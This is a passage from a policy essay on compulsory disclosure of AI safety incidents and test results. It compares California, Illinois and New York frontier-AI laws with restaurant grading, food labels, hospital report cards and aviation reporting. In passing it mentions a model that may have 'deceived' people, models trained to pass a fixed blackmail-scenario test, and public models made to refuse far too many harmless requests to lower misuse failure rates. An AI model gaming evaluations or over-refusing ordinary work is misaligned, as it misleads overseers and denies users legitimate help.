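Toner argued that no current policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to alert the public or even a government body. This is probably too strong. Arnold and Llerena found the state laws unclear, not plainly inapplicable. The EU's code also requires signatories to report serious cyberattacks involving their models, with a deadline of five days. OpenAI had signed the code, and one of the two models was already public, so it may well have had to tell the AI Office. (The European Commission couldn't yet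 impose fines in July.)

Toner was still right that the public would have learned nothing from these rules, because reports under all of them go to officials. If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had until about 4 August to send California the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualified, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI had already published more than that on 21 July.

Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They suggest that laws should require companies to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt. Under such a rule, a company couldn't avoid reporting by disputing whether its model had "deceived" anyone.

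They also want officials to learn more about models that developers use internally before release. Toner proposes running the government's release tests on each company's best internal model about every three months. This would help close a gap in the state laws, which require summaries of "any assessment" of risks from internal use. A company that does no assessment may have nothing to send, like the carmakers that collect no crash data. The laws require its framework to explain how it assesses these risks but set no minimum standards for the assessments, so Arnold and Llerena recommend adding them.

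### What happened when other industries had to disclose

Researchers have studied what happens when a law forces a whole industry to publish. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, and the cards showed an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change.

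They found that restaurants' scores improved. Compared with having no card, an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5.7% and a B by 0.7%, while a C lowered it by only about 1%. If AI buyers responded the same way, developers' fear of publishing a bad number would be exaggerated, at least when everyone else had to publish too.

Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%, but this finding hasn't held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader checked it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found the same drop in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. The cards may have influenced where people ate without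 making them healthier.

In the market for salad dressing, unravelling stopped partway. Before 1994, American manufacturers could choose whether to put nutrition labels on most foods. Alan Mathios used sales data from 20 New York supermarkets in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) to study the effect of making labels compulsory. Before the change, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the high-fat ones didn't.

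The fattiest dressings lost a lot of sales after the new labels appeared, as Hotz and Xiao also note in their summary of the study. Shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst of unlabelled dressings, or been able to tell which were the fattiest. The AI developers that publish least might similarly lose customers under a compulsory standard, which would give them a reason to oppose one.

Hospital report cards had a worse outcome. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but doctors know things about their patients that the adjustment doesn't capture, so a surgeon worried about the published rate can improve it by turning away patients who look likely to die.

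David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They looked at everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because otherwise a hospital that selected healthier patients would seem to have improved at surgery. After the report cards were introduced, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, sicker patients did worse, and costs rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run, although the cards also seemed to help match the sickest patients with suitable hospitals.

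If a law requires developers to publish test results only when they release a model, a developer could avoid publishing bad results by keeping the model for internal use, where it may run with fewer safeguards. A developer could also make a public model refuse far too many requests, which would lower its failure rate on misuse tests but make it less useful to honest users. Regulators could reduce both problems by testing internal models too and publishing how often each model refuses harmless requests.

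### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System also takes reports from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes names and other identifying details, warns the industry about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports in a public database. The programme has received more than two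 million reports.

In return, a pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension, provided that they sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. This protection has strict limits:

- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of basic competence.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

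The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.

The state AI laws offer only part of this. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests. But developers who report get no relief from penalties. In Illinois, the reports go directly to the attorney general, who enforces the act. In New York, they go to the department that supervises developers, which can pass them on to the state's attorney general. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack gave developers reason to worry about who receives their reports.

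California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections don't mention journalists or outside evaluators, so an employee who wanted to tell METR about a skipped test couldn't rely on them. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

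The aviation system would be hard to copy for AI. Many thousands of pilots file reports, so removing a name usually hides who wrote one, but so few companies train frontier models that a description of an unusual incident might immediately identify the company. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first annual summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The summary has to be anonymised and aggregated. If developers have reported only one or two incidents, officials will struggle to say anything useful about them without identifying the company.

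Pilots' reports also can't show which airline is safest, because reporting is voluntary and one airline's crews may report more often than another's. A similar system for AI would help developers learn from each other's near misses, but customers would still need test results they could compare across developers.

### Protecting the report without excusing negligence

Suppose a developer has a near miss that nobody else knows about. If it came out, the developer would lose 3 units in fines and 2 in reputation. The chance that it comes out anyway is 20%, so the developer loses 1 unit on average by staying silent and 5 by reporting. If the state waives the fine but publishes the report, the developer still loses 2 by reporting, so it stays silent. If the state waives the fine and keeps the developer's name confidential, the developer loses nothing by reporting, so it reports.

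A broader form of protection would shield the developer from liability for the harm itself. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Act (SB 3444), which OpenAI backed in Illinois, came close to this. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, could have been held liable only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, not if it was merely negligent.

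Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who also criticized it. Anat Lior said a company's state of mind is usually legally irrelevant when its activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, gives developers no such protection.

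Excusing negligence when a developer has published a protocol can remove its financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a developer can spend 3 units on precautions that cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 2%, and the disaster would cost other people 100. If the developer has to pay for the harm, its expected cost is 10 without the precautions and 5 with them (3 for the precautions plus 2 in expected damages), so it takes them. If publishing a protocol removes its liability, skipping the precautions costs it nothing, while taking them still costs 3. The protocol could require the precautions, but the developer writes it and can leave them out.

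A better law would protect the act of reporting and leave the developer responsible for its conduct. American law already does this for hospitals. A hospital can send a confidential analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, and the patient's lawyers generally can't use that analysis in court. They can still use the medical records, question the staff and win compensation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyber threats in the way the act allows. According to GovTech, the House draft from June would have extended that act through fiscal 2035.

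Such a law for AI developers could combine several of these features. A developer would promptly report a flaw to an agency that can't prosecute the developer. The state would waive its own fines for an inadvertent violation, unless the developer had recently committed a similar one. Courts couldn't use the report as evidence against the developer, but they could still use its logs, messages and test results. Anyone harmed could still sue. The developer would lose its protection if it lied in the report or knew about the flaw and did nothing.

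The last condition matters because ignoring a known flaw is a clear example of negligence. It would also address part of the fear behind Mark Zuckerberg's email, that research into a problem will later help people sue. A developer that found a flaw, reported it and fixed it promptly would be in a better legal position than one that never looked. That developer would still have to pay for harm its carelessness caused before the discovery, so developers would still have some incentive not to look.

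Confidentiality can't protect published safety results, so they need a different kind of protection. A legislature could provide that a bad result from a standard test isn't by itself proof of negligence. SB 53 already exempts statements from its ban on misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That helps a developer whose honest risk assessment turns out to be wrong, but only against claims under SB 53. A customer could still sue under other laws.

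### Thin reports, easy tests and developers out of reach

Critics of compulsory disclosure often say that companies will publish long documents that reveal little, which is a fair criticism of laws that let developers summarise their own assessments. It is a weaker criticism of laws that require a specific figure. Suppose a law required developers to publish the success rate of attacks within ten tries, with safeguards on and with a published definition of success. If that definition required working instructions, the hypothetical developer in the first section would have to report 18% and couldn't choose 2% instead. Restaurant grades and nutrition labels influenced buyers partly because somebody fixed the measure in advance.

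Developers could still train their models to pass a fixed test, as Anthropic's experience with blackmail scenarios suggests. The Los Angeles restaurant grades had a similar problem. After the cards appeared, many scores clustered at or just above 90, the minimum for an A, which suggests that inspectors rounded up. An agency could keep its test questions secret, replace them regularly and have outsiders run the tests. It would also have to keep some old questions to tell whether a worse score meant a worse model or a harder test.

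Another objection is that small companies can't afford the paperwork. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent state rules would burden smaller businesses most. This is a good argument for uniform rules, but the three frontier laws already largely avoid the problem. They don't cover a company that only builds on somebody else's model, and they don't require a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million to publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments. The drawback is that a small company could build a dangerous model and publish almost nothing about it. California's legislature acknowledged that it might need further laws to address this.

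These laws are hardest to enforce against foreign developers. New York's law applies to any frontier developer that makes its models available in the state, and Alibaba or Tencent would easily exceed the revenue threshold. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company that wants American customers can't easily avoid them. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American offices or assets. A developer that trains its models with less than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under these laws, wherever it is based. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more of these models.

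Officials can get comparable results without a foreign developer's cooperation if its model is open-weight. They can download the model and test it themselves, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For models that stay inside a company, whether in China or California, someone would need the power to go in and test them.
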